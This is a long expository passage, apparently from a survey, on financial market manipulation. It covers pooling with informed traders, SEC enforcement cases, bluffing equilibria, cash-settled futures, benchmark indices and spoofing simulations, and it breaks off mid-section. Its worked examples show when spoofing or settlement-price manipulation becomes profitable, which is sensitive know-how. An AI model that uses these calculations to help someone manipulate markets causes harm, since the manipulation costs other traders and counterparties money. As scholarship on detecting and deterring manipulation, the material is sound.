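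Careful modellers therefore check for profitable round trips before they compute any policy. In *Option market making with hedging-induced market impact* (2025), the stated purpose of this check is to find out whether manipulative strategies could be optimal. The paper models an options dealer who trades the underlying asset to offset risk, which moves the asset's price. It proves that buying the asset and immediately selling it always loses money, with larger losses on larger trades, and that longer round trips do not earn a profit either. The proofs count only what the dealer pays and receives for these trades, not changes in the value of the dealer's other holdings, so they do not rule out a profit in a second market.

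## Passing for an informed trader

A large purchase moves the price because investors suspect that the buyer knows something. Price-impact rules leave out this suspicion, which an uninformed trader can provoke on purpose. In Allen and Gale's 1992 model, a large trader does this by buying shares and later selling them, without spreading rumours or doing anything to change the company. Some large buyers know that the stock is undervalued, perhaps because a takeover is coming. Others have no such information and only want to sell at a higher price. Investors cannot tell which kind of buyer made the purchase, so they raise their estimate of the stock's value, but by less than if they knew the buyer was informed. The uninformed buyer then sells to them before the truth comes out. Economists call it *pooling* when two types of trader behave identically, so that the market has to treat them alike.

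### Why mimicry limits itself

Suppose an asset is worth 120 if the buyer is informed and 100 if not, and a share *m* of buyers are manipulators. Competing investors who know *m* will then pay 100 + 20(1 − *m*) after they see a purchase. A manipulator who bought at 104 gains 6 when *m* is 0.5 and nothing when *m* is 0.8. As more people manipulate, a purchase becomes weaker evidence of good news, and beyond 0.8 nobody can profit by joining them. This also makes enforcement harder, because if regulators reduce *m* from 0.5 to 0.2, each remaining manipulator's gain rises from 6 to 12.

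Investors who buy at 110 when *m* is 0.5 break even on average. They lose 10 when the seller was a manipulator and gain 10 when the seller was informed. The people who sold at 104 lose an average of 6 per share, because half the time the shares were worth 120. If they had recognised the large purchase at once, they would have asked for 110 and the manipulator would have gained nothing. The manipulation therefore works only if some people sell before they notice the buyer, or sell because they need the cash.

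Manipulation also requires informed buyers who sometimes sell early. If they all held their shares until the good news came out, any early seller would have to be a manipulator, and investors would pay only 100. When *m* is 0.5, manipulation makes money only if informed buyers sell early more than a quarter of the time. At exactly a quarter, one early seller in five is informed, so the price is 104.

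But an informed buyer who sells at 110 gives up shares that will be worth 120. Aggarwal and Wu (2006), in *Stock Market Manipulations*, explain that informed buyers may still sell early because holding shares for a long time is costly. The wait may be long, and a company insider may not want so much wealth in one stock. In the example, informed buyers sell early only if waiting would cost them at least 20*m* per share. If it costs them 6, they stop selling early once *m* passes 0.3, so the manipulators lose their cover well before *m* reaches 0.8.

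### Investors who look for information

In Aggarwal and Wu's own model, the manipulator is an insider who knows the company's prospects are bad. The insider would normally bet against the stock, but US rules restrict insiders from short selling their own company's shares (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price). The insider buys shares instead, to look like someone with good news.

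Uninformed holders own all the shares at first, and they sell more as the price rises. The insider buys from them. *Information seekers*, who have no inside knowledge and try to infer it from prices and trading volume, see the purchase and start buying too. The insider then sells to them. This does not push the price back down, because the information seekers want twice as many shares as the insider has for sale. Later, the true value becomes public.

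If the price starts at *a*, and the information seekers think the stock is worth *W* after seeing the purchase, then *N* of them bid the price up to

*a* + (*W* − *a*) *N*/(*N* + 1).

The insider buys at a price halfway between *a* and the selling price. If the share is again worth either 120 or 100, with a one-in-ten chance of good news, *a* is 102. If half of the buyers are manipulators, *W* is 110. With one information seeker, the insider buys at 104 and sells at 106. With nine, the insider buys at 105.60 and sells at 109.20, and also trades more shares, so the total profit is more than three times as large.

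In this model, having more people look for information may make prices less accurate, though it should normally make them more accurate. Their competition for shares makes manipulation more profitable. It also raises the price at which honest informed buyers can sell early, so more of them do, and manipulators become harder to tell apart from them. Manipulation is still limited, because if insiders with bad news always bought, a purchase would carry no information and the price would not rise.

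### The enforcement cases

Aggarwal and Wu then collected 142 manipulation cases that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pursued between January 1990 and October 2001. About 48% involved over-the-counter stocks, which trade outside the main exchanges and are often small and illiquid. Only three cases involved the New York Stock Exchange. Brokers took part in 64% of the cases and company insiders in 48%, which fits the idea that a manipulator has to look like someone who might have private information.

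In the 51 cases where a comparison was possible, the manipulated stocks returned about 6 percentage points more per day than similar stocks during the manipulation. About 6% of their shares changed hands daily, compared with 0.5% for the similar stocks. They were also more volatile before, during and after the manipulation. On average, prices rose by 221% up to the midpoint of the manipulation and by another 174% in the second half, then fell by 27% over the following year. Contrary to the model, prices did not fall back to where they had started, though a year may be too short for that.

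The researchers did not know when each manipulator switched from buying to selling, so they treated the first half of each episode as buying and the second half as selling. Turnover roughly doubled from the first half to the second, but with so few stocks the difference was not statistically significant. Over whole episodes, prices rose significantly more in stocks with high turnover, as the model predicts if turnover reflects the number of information seekers. In the second half alone, the difference in price rises was not significant.

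These results show that manipulators can often sell for much more than they paid, but not that they can do so by trading alone. Manipulators spread rumours in 56% of the cases, and in 40% they used nominee accounts or *wash trades*, in which a person trades with themselves to fake activity. In one case, the SEC alleged that executives and a stock promoter drove the price of WAMEX Holdings from $1.375 to $22 a share using nominee accounts, prearranged block trades and false claims about the company's funding. There is also a selection problem, because a price that soars and then collapses attracts investigators, while an attempt that fails to move the price probably never reaches them.

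### When every equilibrium contains manipulation

Allen and Gale showed that manipulation can happen in equilibrium, but their model also has equilibria without it, and their result requires restrictions on what the informed trader may do. A setting where manipulation occurs in every equilibrium would be more useful for prediction, and Chakraborty and Yilmaz (2004) found one in *Informed Manipulation*. Their manipulator is an informed trader who first trades in the wrong direction, at a loss, to pass for an uninformed one.

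In the model, an asset is worth 1 with probability λ and 0 otherwise. In each of *T* periods, a single trader can buy one unit from competing market makers, sell them one unit or do nothing. The trader either knows the asset's value or is uninformed. The market makers set every price equal to the asset's expected value, given all the trades so far. After the last period the value becomes public.

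The theorem needs three conditions:

- The market makers are unsure whether the trader is informed.
- After any sequence of trades, an uninformed trader might still buy, sell or wait, each with at least some minimum probability that does not depend on prices.
- There are enough periods left to recover an early loss.

To see why every equilibrium must then contain manipulation, suppose one did not. Informed traders would never buy on bad news or sell on good news, so the market makers would conclude that anyone who did both was uninformed, and would return to a price of λ permanently. An insider who knows that the asset is worthless could then buy one unit, losing at most 1, and sell one unit at λ in each remaining period, for a total profit of at least λ(*T* − 1) − 1. An honest insider sells at lower prices, because the market makers suspect bad news, and earns at most *k*λ*T*, where *k*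 is a fixed number below 1. With enough periods, buying first is more profitable, so honest trading cannot be an equilibrium. Chakraborty and Yilmaz also proved that an equilibrium exists, so it must contain manipulation.

The theorem doesn't specify how often insiders manipulate. In a three-period example, the trader is informed with probability 0.9, λ is 0.25, and the trader cannot wait. An insider who knows that the asset is worth 1 and buys honestly pays 0.864, 0.925 and 0.961, for a profit of 0.251. If the market makers expected honesty, the insider could instead sell one unit at 0.017, buy two at 0.25 each, and make 0.517. In equilibrium, the insider starts with a sale only about 1.6% of the time. The market makers allow for the trick and charge 0.347 and 0.421 for the later purchases, so it earns no more than honest buying. Their suspicion keeps manipulation rare but doesn't eliminate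 it, as with the share *m* of manipulators.

The equilibrium depends heavily on the number of trading rounds. In Takayama's related model, from *Price Manipulation, Dynamic Informed Trading and Tame Equilibria*, the informed trader can trade in each round only with a small probability μ. With up to about 1/μ rounds, the only equilibrium has no manipulation. This makes sense because the trader then expects to trade about once and has no later trade in which to recover a loss. Between about 1/μ and 1/μ² rounds, there is still only one equilibrium, but it involves manipulation. With more rounds, there are several equilibria with manipulation, so an outsider can no longer work out exactly what the trader will do.

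Bluffing can occur without a long horizon when other traders are also well informed. *Microstructure Bluffing with Nested Information* (Chakraborty and Yılmaz, 2007) adds a large group of followers who know whether the first trader is informed but not whether the news is good or bad. If the insider always traded honestly, the followers would copy the first trade and compete away any later profit. An insider with bad news can therefore buy first, wait for the followers to start buying, and sell to them. With these followers, bluffing occurs in every equilibrium even with only two trading periods, whatever the probability that the first trader is informed.

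People in a laboratory manipulated much more readily than these models suggest. *An Experimental Analysis of Dynamic Informed Trading* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave 80 students the role of the insider and had a computer quote equilibrium prices. When the spread was narrow, students traded against their own information at least once in at least 95% of rounds. When it was wide, which made such trades cost more, they did so in about two-thirds of rounds. They manipulated even in rounds of only five periods, where the researchers had expected no manipulation. Some of this was confusion, since in 75 of 480 rounds a student traded against their information in the very last period, which can only lose money. The computer also took its prices from a fixed table, so its pricing did not adjust as students manipulated more.

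### When prices guide investment

The manipulators in Allen and Gale's model buy first, but under some conditions only selling first can work. *Manipulation and the Allocational Role of Prices* (Goldstein and Guembel, 2008) models a firm whose manager looks at the share price before deciding on an investment, because traders may know things about the investment that the manager doesn't. A speculator, who is only sometimes informed, can trade in two rounds before the manager decides.

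Suppose the investment will either gain 60 or lose 40, with equal probability. It is worth 10 on average, so without further information the manager would go ahead. Now the manager sees heavy selling and infers that the speculator has either bad news or no news. If the speculator is informed with probability α, these two cases have probabilities α/2 and 1 − α, and the manager cancels the investment if

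(α/2)(−40) + (1 − α)(10) < 0,

that is, if α is greater than one third. An uninformed speculator can exploit this by selling short in the first round and again in the second. The price falls, the manager cancels an investment that was worth 10 on average, and the speculator buys the shares back cheaply. The speculator also gains in a second way. The first-round price includes some value for the information that later trading might bring to the manager, and an uninformed speculator knows that no such information is coming.

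Buying fails on both counts because the buyer pays for information that will not arrive, and if the purchases lead the manager to make a bad investment, the firm loses value while the buyer owns its shares. Misleading a manager hurts the firm on average, so only someone who has bet against the firm can profit from it.

If the manager did not use the share price, the speculator would never trade in the first round without information. Suppose the manager does use it, and the investment's average value is positive but small enough that selling easily stops the investment. Then, under a standard restriction on how people interpret unexpected trades, every equilibrium contains manipulation. The amount of manipulation is also limited here, because if manipulators misled the manager so often that using the price did more harm than good, the manager would ignore it and selling would no longer affect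 the investment decision.

The enforcement cases give little support to this mechanism, since fewer than 1% of them involved attempts to push a price down. The low figure may only reflect the difficulty of selling short, which is Aggarwal and Wu's explanation. A trader who sells and lets a manager draw the wrong conclusion is also much harder to prosecute than one who spreads rumours.

Mimicry in this model requires the right reputation and some private knowledge. Goldstein and Guembel added traders who are never informed, and found an equilibrium in which they stay out of the market. Such a trader would lose money because he would sometimes sell when the speculator had good news. The original speculator knows that nobody better informed is on the other side.

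### Bluffing and credibility

Poker has the same structure. Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* solves a game with three cards, numbered 1 to 3. Each player puts one unit into the pot and receives one card. They may then bet one more unit or pass, and a player who passes after the other has bet gives up the pot. The first player has many optimal strategies, some of which involve no bluffing. The second player's only optimal strategy requires betting exactly one third of the time when holding the 1 after the first player has passed.

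That rate makes a first player who holds the 2 indifferent between calling the bet and giving up. The second player always bets with the 3 and bets with the 1 at some rate *r*, so calling wins 2 with probability *r*/(1 + *r*) and otherwise loses 2, while giving up always loses 1. The two choices have the same expected value when *r* is one third, which makes one bet in four a bluff. Bluffing would be profitable if the second player never did it, because a first player with the 2 would always give up, but it would lose if the second player did it more than a third of the time, because the first player would always call.

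Whether bluffing is necessary depends on the stakes. With a bet of *b* and an initial stake of *a*, the rate becomes *b*/(2*a* + *b*), but only while *b* is less than 2*a*. With larger bets, the first player can pass with the 3, call any bet with it, and give up with the 2. A bluff then loses *b*/2 on average, which is at least as bad as the loss of *a* from passing, so the second player no longer needs to bluff, even though the cards and the possible moves are the same.

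A poker player's bluff has cover because the same player would also have bet on a strong hand. Over a longer relationship, a person can build cover by behaving well. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) analysed situations where someone must decide whether to trust another person whose motives are uncertain and can be inferred only from that person's actions. People become credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, and at some point they may benefit from exploiting that credibility.

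Suppose a dishonest adviser can gain 1 by lying today, after which nobody will listen, or 10 by lying next year if people still trust the adviser. The adviser does better by being honest today as long as the chance of being trusted next year is above one in ten. An observer who saw only this year's advice could not tell this adviser from an honest one. Starting with small stakes limits early losses, but it does not expose an adviser who is willing to wait for larger stakes. The insider who opens with a losing trade similarly accepts a loss now to seem uninformed and profit later.

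### What breaks the mimicry

Publishing everyone's trades can enable manipulation instead of preventing it. In a 1995 model by Michael Fishman and Kathleen Hagerty, described by Chakraborty and Yilmaz, an insider who has no news can trade, publish the trade as required, and profit when other traders conclude that there must be news. Publishing facts about the company is more promising, because it narrows the gap between what investors think the asset might be worth and its actual value. If investors in the example already knew that the value could not exceed 104, they would not pay more than that, whatever purchases they saw.

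Aggarwal and Wu found only two cases on the NASDAQ Small Cap Market, which had disclosure rules similar to those of the main NASDAQ market, and 68 in over-the-counter markets, where the rules were much looser. Both kinds of market trade small companies, so the difference suggests that the rules helped. The comparison is rough because the counts are not adjusted for how many companies each market had.

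Showing who is trading would end wash trades, since everyone could see the same person on both sides. It could hinder or help a manipulator who really buys and sells. Investors could ignore buyers who are never informed, but they would find a company director's purchase even more convincing if they knew who made it. They could also see when a large buyer started to sell, but this would expose the manipulator only if informed buyers did not sell early too.

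A more reliable approach is to give informed traders a way to prove they are informed that a manipulator cannot profitably copy. In the earlier example, a buyer who paid 104 might make a binding promise to keep 80% of the shares until the truth came out. If the promise convinced investors, they would pay 120 for the rest. A manipulator who made the same promise would receive 120 for a fifth of the shares and 100 for each of the others, which averages 104 and leaves no profit. An informed buyer whose cost of waiting is 10 per share would gain an average of 8 per share, compared with 6 from selling everything early when *m* is 0.5. Traders in Aggarwal and Wu's model cannot do this, because investors see only the first purchase and informed buyers cannot commit to holding their shares.

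Goldstein and Guembel suggest that a moderate cost of selling short could separate traders in a similar way. A speculator with bad news expects to earn more from selling than one with no news, because the firm may invest anyway, and its shares will then be worth less if the news really was bad. A cost between the two expected profits would deter the uninformed seller but not the informed one. If regulators set the cost too high, it would keep the bad news out of the market too. The firm could also commit to cancelling the investment only after very heavy selling, so that an uninformed short seller would risk a loss. But it would then sometimes make investments that the manager had good reason to think were bad.

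## Thin markets and outside positions

Most of the manipulators described so far had to take their profit in the same market whose price they moved. A thin market makes the price easier to move but the profit harder to take, because each purchase raises the price more and each later sale lowers it more.

If a market becomes ten times thinner, so that every trade moves the price ten times as far, all gains and losses from price impact grow tenfold. A round trip that lost 50 now loses 500, while one that broke even still does. Thinness makes an unprofitable round trip profitable only if the impact rule already favoured the trader but the gain was too small to cover the fees. Many of the manipulators Aggarwal and Wu studied chose thinly traded stocks, but they often also used rumours or had an insider's standing.

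The calculation changes if the trader also owns something outside the market whose value depends on the market's price. Suppose a trader holds a contract that pays a stock's Friday closing price for each share it covers. Buying the stock late on Friday raises the payout, and the trader does not have to sell the contract to collect it. The trader may lose money on the stock, but the contract can cover many more shares than the trader needs to buy, so the increase in the payout can exceed the loss.

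### How much the position adds

Let the contract cover *N* units, and let each unit bought raise the price by *k*. If the trader buys *q* units, the price rises by *kq* and the contract gains *kNq*. Under the midway rule, the trader pays an average of *kq*/2 above the starting price for each unit. Suppose that the price returns to its starting level after the contract pays out, and that the trader can then sell the units at that level. The purchases lose *kq*²/2, and the net gain is

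*kNq* − *kq*²/2.

Buying one more unit adds *k*(*N* − *q*) to the trader's net gain, so the trader should keep buying until *q* = *N*, for a total net gain of *kN*²/2. In a thin market with *k* = 0.01 and *N* = 1,000, the price rises by 10. The trader gains 10,000 on the contract and loses 5,000 on the purchases, for a net gain of 5,000. In a deep market with *k* = 0.001, the best purchase is still 1,000 units, but the net gain is only 500. Without the contract, the same purchases would lose 5,000 in the thin market and 500 in the deep one.

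Spreads and fees add a cost of *c* per unit. The trader then buys *N* − *c*/*k* units and nets (*kN* − *c*)²/(2*k*), provided that *kN* is greater than *c*. Otherwise even the first unit costs more than it adds to the contract's value. If *c* is 2, the trader in the thin market buys 800 units and nets 3,200, while the trader in the deep market should not manipulate. But thin markets usually have wider spreads. Manipulation is profitable only if the contract covers more than *c*/*k* units, and that minimum stays the same if *c* and *k* both rise tenfold.

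The trader may have to sell the purchased units in the same thin market. If the price has already returned to its starting level, the sales push it below that level and cost another *kq*²/2. The most profitable purchase then falls to *N*/2 and the net gain to *kN*²/4, or 2,500 in the thin market. If the price instead stays up until the trader's own sales bring it down, the purchases and sales break even. Each further unit bought then adds *kN* to the contract's payoff at no net cost, and only the trader's funds or a position limit would stop the buying.

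Whoever sold the contract loses what the trader gains on it. If the sellers had foreseen the rise of 10 and charged 10 more per unit, the trader would have lost 5,000 overall. But once the trader owns the contract, the price paid for it no longer matters, and buying the stock still brings in a net 5,000. An agent that takes over an existing position therefore has a reason to manipulate, even if nobody could have profited by setting up the position for that purpose.

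### Futures that settle in cash

Some futures end with delivery of the goods. Others settle in cash, which means the holder receives or pays the difference between the agreed price and an official price at expiry. That official price usually comes from the *spot market*, where people trade the asset itself. A cash-settled future is therefore an outside position of the kind just described.

Huberman and Stanzl showed that an uninformed trader in Kyle's model cannot profit from trading in the spot market alone. In 1992, Praveen Kumar and Duane Seppi studied the same kind of market with cash-settled futures added. According to Capuano, they found that an uninformed manipulator can then expect to profit. The round-trip test would therefore pass a spot market that traders can profitably manipulate, because the test does not count their positions in other markets.

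Contract markets are often much larger than the spot markets used to settle the contracts. *Competition and Manipulation in Derivative Contract Markets* (Zhang, 2021) gives the example of natural gas at the Houston Ship Channel, where the price benchmark is based on about 1.4 million units of gas traded per week. The outstanding futures for many delivery months cover more than 75 million units, so a trader with even a small share of them could hold a position larger than the week's spot trading.

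In Zhang's model, *n* dealers hold contracts and then bid for the good in an auction, and the auction price settles the contracts. Each extra contract leads its holder to bid for 1/(*n* − 1) more units at every price, regardless of how deep the market is. This resembles the simpler calculation, where the best purchase is *N* whatever the value of *k*. Depth does affect how far the price moves. If the dealers hold *c*₁, …, *c*ₙ contracts, with short positions as negative numbers, the auction price differs from the good's true value by

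(*c*₁ + … + *c*ₙ) / (*n*(*n* − 2)κ),

where κ measures each dealer's capacity to store the good. Suppose that there are five dealers with κ = 10, and that one of them holds 1,000 contracts and the others none. The price ends up 6.67 too high. If ten dealers share the same total capacity, so that κ = 5, it ends up only 2.50 too high. If a second dealer is short 1,000 contracts, the two distortions cancel, although both dealers are still trying to move the price.

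Zhang also lets the dealers choose how many contracts to buy. They may buy more than they need for insurance because they expect to profit from moving the settlement price. Only the risk of holding so many contracts limits them. An agent that can trade in both markets may therefore build up the outside position itself. The incentive is strong if the contracts don't become more expensive as the agent buys them, because the net gain *kN*²/2 quadruples when the position doubles. A forecast based only on the agent's initial position would miss this buildup.

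Zhang suggests distinguishing manipulation from ordinary strategic trading by asking whether the trader's spot trades would still maximise profit if the trader held no contracts. This test is more useful for prediction than the legal standard of intent, because one can apply it by computing the best policy with and without the contracts.

Replacing cash settlement with physical delivery does not solve the problem. Zhang's model gives the same results under either rule. *Manipulation of Cash-Settled Futures Contracts* (Pirrong, 2001) shows that for any cash-settled contract, one can design a delivery-settled contract that is harder for a large buyer to *corner*, which means buying so much that others must pay the buyer's price. However, large sellers can manipulate that delivery-settled contract more easily.

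### Published benchmarks

Ledgerwood and Carpenter, in *A Framework for the Analysis of Market Manipulation*, divide these schemes into a *trigger*, the trade that moves the price; a *target*, the position that gains; and a *nexus*, the price that connects them. In their example, a website publishes the average price of recent condominium sales, and nineteen condominiums have sold for $500,000 each. The manipulator sells one for $100,000, which lowers the average to $480,000, and then buys 50 at the published average. The sale loses $400,000 and the purchases save $1 million, for a net gain of $600,000.

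The size of the discount doesn't affect whether this works. If the index averages *n* sales and the manipulator sells at a discount of *D*, the index falls by *D*/*n*. Buying *M* condominiums at the index price then saves *MD*/*n*, which exceeds the loss of *D* whenever *M* is greater than *n*. With 20 sales in the index, the manipulator must buy at least 21 condominiums to profit. With 100 sales, buying 50 would lose money at any discount. This is also why benchmark designers try to include as many transactions as they can.

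The manipulator in this example doesn't need to dominate the market, since anyone can find a buyer by asking for too little. The sale misleads because people normally assume sellers want the best price they can get, so they take a low price as evidence of low value. But the scheme works only if other sellers keep trusting the index after an obviously strange sale, and keep selling at the index price while somebody buys 50 units.

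Three of the five cases that Ledgerwood and Carpenter discuss come from energy markets, where published indices are often based on surveys of a small number of trades. In one, an energy broker traded at poor prices during the period used to set the settlement price, to benefit a related options position.

A deep market can still be worth manipulating if the outside position is large enough. With *k* = 0.001 and *N* = 10,000, the net gain is 50,000, ten times what the smaller position earned in the thin market. According to Zhang, banks have paid more than $10 billion in fines for manipulating foreign exchange rates, in one of the world's most liquid markets. Agarwalla, Jacob and Varma (2014), in *High Frequency Manipulation at Futures Expiry*, note that investigators have also found manipulation in some of the largest and most liquid futures markets. Their study concerns India, where the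 securities regulator identified an alleged manipulation of the settlement price of cash-settled stock futures in September 2012.

### Options near expiry

An options dealer can be in the same position as the holder of a cash-settled future. A call option pays the amount by which the underlying asset's price exceeds a fixed level, so a dealer who owns many calls could buy the asset shortly before expiry to raise the calls' payout. *Option market making with hedging-induced market impact* proves that its dealer cannot profit from trading the underlying asset alone, but it also considers this possibility.

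Suppose the order book has *m* units per unit of price at every level, and the spread never falls below δ. The paper's condition then implies that a dealer who owns *N* calls loses money by pushing the price if *N* is at most δ*m*. This is the same as the earlier threshold, with *c* = δ/2 because the dealer pays half the spread on each unit, and *k* = 1/(2*m*) because each unit moves the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer by that amount.

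In the paper's main simulation, δ is 0.02 and *m* is 100, so the proof rules out profitable manipulation only for dealers with at most two calls. In a thinner version, *m* is 2.5 and a single call exceeds the threshold. Manipulation above the threshold may still lose money because of fixed fees or a temporarily wide spread. The paper also shows that the possible gain is bounded, so a best policy can still exist.

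### Spoofing at nine levels of liquidity

Spoofers typically have no outside position, so it is less obvious how thinness affects them. *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a simulated market with 26 agents. These were a spoofer, a market maker, twelve traders that ignore the order book, and twelve that use recent orders to estimate how likely a bid or an offer is to trade. The spoofer can mislead this last group.

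The market maker posts a ladder of bids and offers around the asset's estimated value. The researchers varied the gap between its best bid and best offer, and the spacing between the rungs of the ladder, which gave nine levels of liquidity. Each time the spoofer arrives, it posts an order to buy 200 units just below the best bid and offers a single unit for sale at some distance, or *offset*, above the estimated value. In one version, the researchers tried a range of offsets at each level and kept the most profitable, averaging 40,000 simulations for each offset. These were the best offsets, in ticks (the smallest possible price steps):

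| Gap between best quotes | Rungs 10 apart | Rungs 50 apart | Rungs 100 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| 64 | 40 | 80 | 110 |
| 256 | 100 | 110 | 140 |

The spoofer did best by selling often at a small margin in the most liquid market, and less often at a margin 14 times as large in the thinnest. Its total profit was much higher in thin markets but positive at all nine liquidity levels. Profit was also positive for a simple spoofer that always used an offset of one tick, and for one that chose its offset by reinforcement learning.

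Liquidity hurts the spoofer in two ways. The market maker's offers near the true value make other traders less likely to raise their bids, and when traders do raise them, those offers sell first because they are cheaper than the spoofer's. But liquidity also protects the spoofer, because the market maker's bids are ahead of its 200-unit buy order, so the order seldom trades. In a thin market, the order is more exposed, and a spoofer that was slow to replace it bought more units by mistake.

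A spoofer that arrived about every 50 steps earned more in every market than one that arrived every 167, and the advantage was largest where liquidity was high. The faster spoofer's profit was 34.5% higher in the most liquid market and 12.6% higher in the thinnest.

Two features of the design limit what one can conclude. The simulation values the spoofer's final holdings at the asset's true value, so the spoofer avoids one of the main disadvantages of a thin market, having to close its position there. The comparison markets contain no spoofer, so the experiment doesn't distinguish the profit due to the large order from the profit anyone could make by offering units above their value. In the most liquid market, where Gu and colleagues observe that the spoofer behaves more like a regular trader, much of the profit may come from such offers.

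The researchers also built the 200-unit spoof order into every version, so the reinforcement learner chose only the offset. The experiment therefore measures how profitable spoofing is but doesn't test whether a learner would discover it.

### Do spoofers prefer thin markets?

Other evidence seems to point the opposite way. Gu and colleagues cite *Learning Unfair Trading*, by Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015), as finding that liquidity favours spoofing because orders fill faster in liquid markets. In that paper's model, a trader moves between squares on a small grid when its orders fill. Each square represents a different combination of holdings in two contracts. An obstacle in one square represents poor liquidity in one of the contracts, and spoofing can move it out of the way. From one starting square, the trader reaches the target in two steps by spoofing, compared with four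 by trading honestly.

In this model, the trader needs liquidity for orders to fill, but the reason to spoof is that liquidity is poor. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues assumed these effects when they set up the grid, and they chose a layout in which manipulation could be optimal. The model shows that spoofing can be the best policy under those assumptions, but it isn't evidence about which real markets spoofers prefer.

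Lee, Eom and Park studied orders on the Korea Exchange, and their results suggest that spoofers target small, volatile stocks. Wang, however, studied spoofing in Taiwan's index futures, which are heavily traded.

These two findings may not conflict. The Korean study could compare many stocks, some more thinly traded than others. Evidence from a single busy market shows that spoofing happens there, but it doesn't show that spoofing would be rarer in a quieter one.

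Another possibility is that spoofers earn more per unit in thin markets but trade more units in busy ones. A spoofer who earns 5 cents a unit on 200 units a day makes $10, while one who earns 1 cent on 5,000 units makes $50. Coscia relied on volume in futures, earning at most about $140 per round. The simulated spoofer could not do this because it offered only one unit at a time, which may be why the simulation favored thin markets so strongly.

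*Liquidity* also refers to several things that don't always occur together. A spoofer wants few competing orders near the current price, so that the price moves easily, and many people willing to trade, so that the real order fills. A contract can trade heavily all day and still have very few orders at particular moments, and a trader who can predict those moments gets both advantages.

Spoofers in heavily traded contracts may hold outside positions. Index futures are closely tied to options and to the shares in the index, so a small price movement could be worth a lot to someone with a large holding in one of those markets.

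Exchange records could distinguish between these explanations if they showed each spoofer's profit per attempt, number of attempts and holdings in related markets. If volume explains spoofing in busy contracts, the spoofers there should make many small gains and hold little in related markets. If outside positions explain it, the spoofers should often lose money in the market they spoof and make it back in another.

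## How the other agents form their beliefs

Coscia's large orders moved prices only because other traders took them as a sign of demand. If everyone had ignored the order book, those orders would have earned him nothing. An agent benefits from manipulating others when it gains more from their response to a signal than it loses by sending the signal.

Write *c* for what a misleading signal costs the sender and *g* for what the response is worth to the sender. Misleading others is profitable when *g* is greater than *c*. But the others also need a reason to respond. Suppose they gain *b* by responding to an honest signal and lose *l* by responding to a misleading one, and a share *s* of all signals are misleading. Responding is worthwhile on average if

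(1 − *s*)*b* > *sl*,

which means that *s* is below *b*/(*b* + *l*). If *b* is 1 and *l* is 3, sensible people should keep responding until a quarter of the signals are misleading. What these quantities are in a given setting depends on how the other agents turn what they see into beliefs.

### Traders who read the order book

Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021), in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, simulated a market with the two kinds of ordinary trader that Gu and colleagues later used. Those who ignore the order book estimate the asset's value from their own noisy observations and ask for a random profit margin. The others, whom we can call readers, also learn from recent orders. A reader who wants to buy estimates that a bid at price *P* will trade with probability

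*f*(*P*) = *A*(*P*) / (*A*(*P*) + *R*(*P*)),

where *A*(*P*) counts recent offers at or below *P* and successful bids at or below *P*, and *R*(*P*) counts failed bids at or above *P*. If a unit is worth *v* to the reader, it chooses the price that maximises (*v* − *P*)*f*(*P*).

Suppose *v* is 110 and the reader is choosing between bids of 100 and 104. If *A* is 6 and *R* is 4 at 100, the lower bid has an estimated 60% chance of success and an expected gain of 6. If *A* is 9 and *R* is 1 at 104, the higher bid has a 90% chance and an expected gain of 5.4, so the reader bids 100. A spoofer then posts a large bid at 101, which goes unfilled long enough to count as ten failed bids. The estimated chance at 100 drops to 6 in 20 and the expected gain to 3. The estimate at 104 doesn't change, because failed bids at 101 aren't evidence that a higher bid would fail, so the reader now bids 104.

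The spoofer uses the same 200-unit buy order as in Gu and colleagues' experiment. Here the other traders buy and sell single units and the spoofer reacts instantly, so the order never trades and *c* is zero.

Wang and colleagues ran nine versions of the market, which differed in how much the asset's value jumped around and how good the traders' own information was. For each version, they looked for equilibria in which no trader would gain by switching to another of eleven strategies, four of which read the book. These are some of the results with 65 traders (two figures mean that they found equilibria with different shares of readers):

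| Jumps in value | Traders' own information | Readers without a spoofer | Readers with a spoofer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Poor | 94% | 74% or 80% |
| Medium | Fair | 56% | 52% |
| Large | Good | 37% | 29% or none |
| Large | Fair | 32% or 37% | None |

Reading the order book is most useful to traders who know little themselves, and least useful when the value jumps so much that old orders are out of date. Spoofing usually reduces the number of traders who read the book, but seldom to zero.

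One reason traders keep reading the order book despite spoofing is that spoofing removes only a small part of what they gain from it. In the version with 28 traders, small jumps and good information, the traders earned a total of 16,929 when nobody could read the book and about 18,200 when they could. With a spoofer present, they still earned 18,076. Spoofing also becomes less effective as more traders stop reading the book. When most traders were readers, the price rise caused by spoofing tended to grow over time, because readers saw each other's higher bids and took them as confirmation. When most traders ignored the book, the rise faded, so spoofing was less of a threat to the remaining readers.

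Sometimes the readers disappear when a spoofer is present. With 28 traders, medium jumps and good information, readers made up 58% of the traders in one equilibrium without a spoofer. In the only equilibrium the researchers found with a spoofer, there were no readers left to mislead, and the traders' total gains fell from 17,947 to 16,774.

Spoofing added little to the spoofer's own profit. Wang and colleagues measured the profit of a trader that buys below the asset's long-run average value and later sells above it, with and without spoofing in between. Gu and colleagues' experiment lacked this comparison. With 28 traders, it earned 206.1 with spoofing and 201.8 without. With 65 traders, it earned 50.5 with spoofing and 46.3 without. So most of the profit came from ordinary trading. But in a further experiment where this trader could choose whether to spoof, it always spoofed in every equilibrium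 with a fully visible order book. Spoofing was therefore part of its best policy among the few available.

The damage to others was much larger than this profit. When a spoofer entered the 28-trader markets and nobody changed strategy, the readers together lost an average of 184. The traders who ignored the book gained 19, because they could sell to readers who were bidding too much.

Readers can partly protect themselves. A spoof order works best just behind the best bid, so Wang and colleagues let readers ignore the second price level. Readers lost little useful information by doing so, and once traders could choose this strategy, spoofing no longer reduced their total gains significantly. A spoofer could move its order further from the best bid, but orders there had less effect on ordinary readers. An earlier paper with the same title, Wang and Wellman's *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*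 (2017), suggested giving recent orders more weight, which made readers less susceptible in preliminary tests.

### Trend followers

Some traders look only at prices, buying after a rise and selling after a fall. *Price Manipulation with Positive Feedback Traders* (Ohashi, 2011) adds such trend followers to Huberman and Stanzl's market. If the price rose by one unit in the last period, they buy β units of the asset in this one. In the simplest case, each unit bought raises the price permanently by λ, and every trade executes at the price after its own impact.

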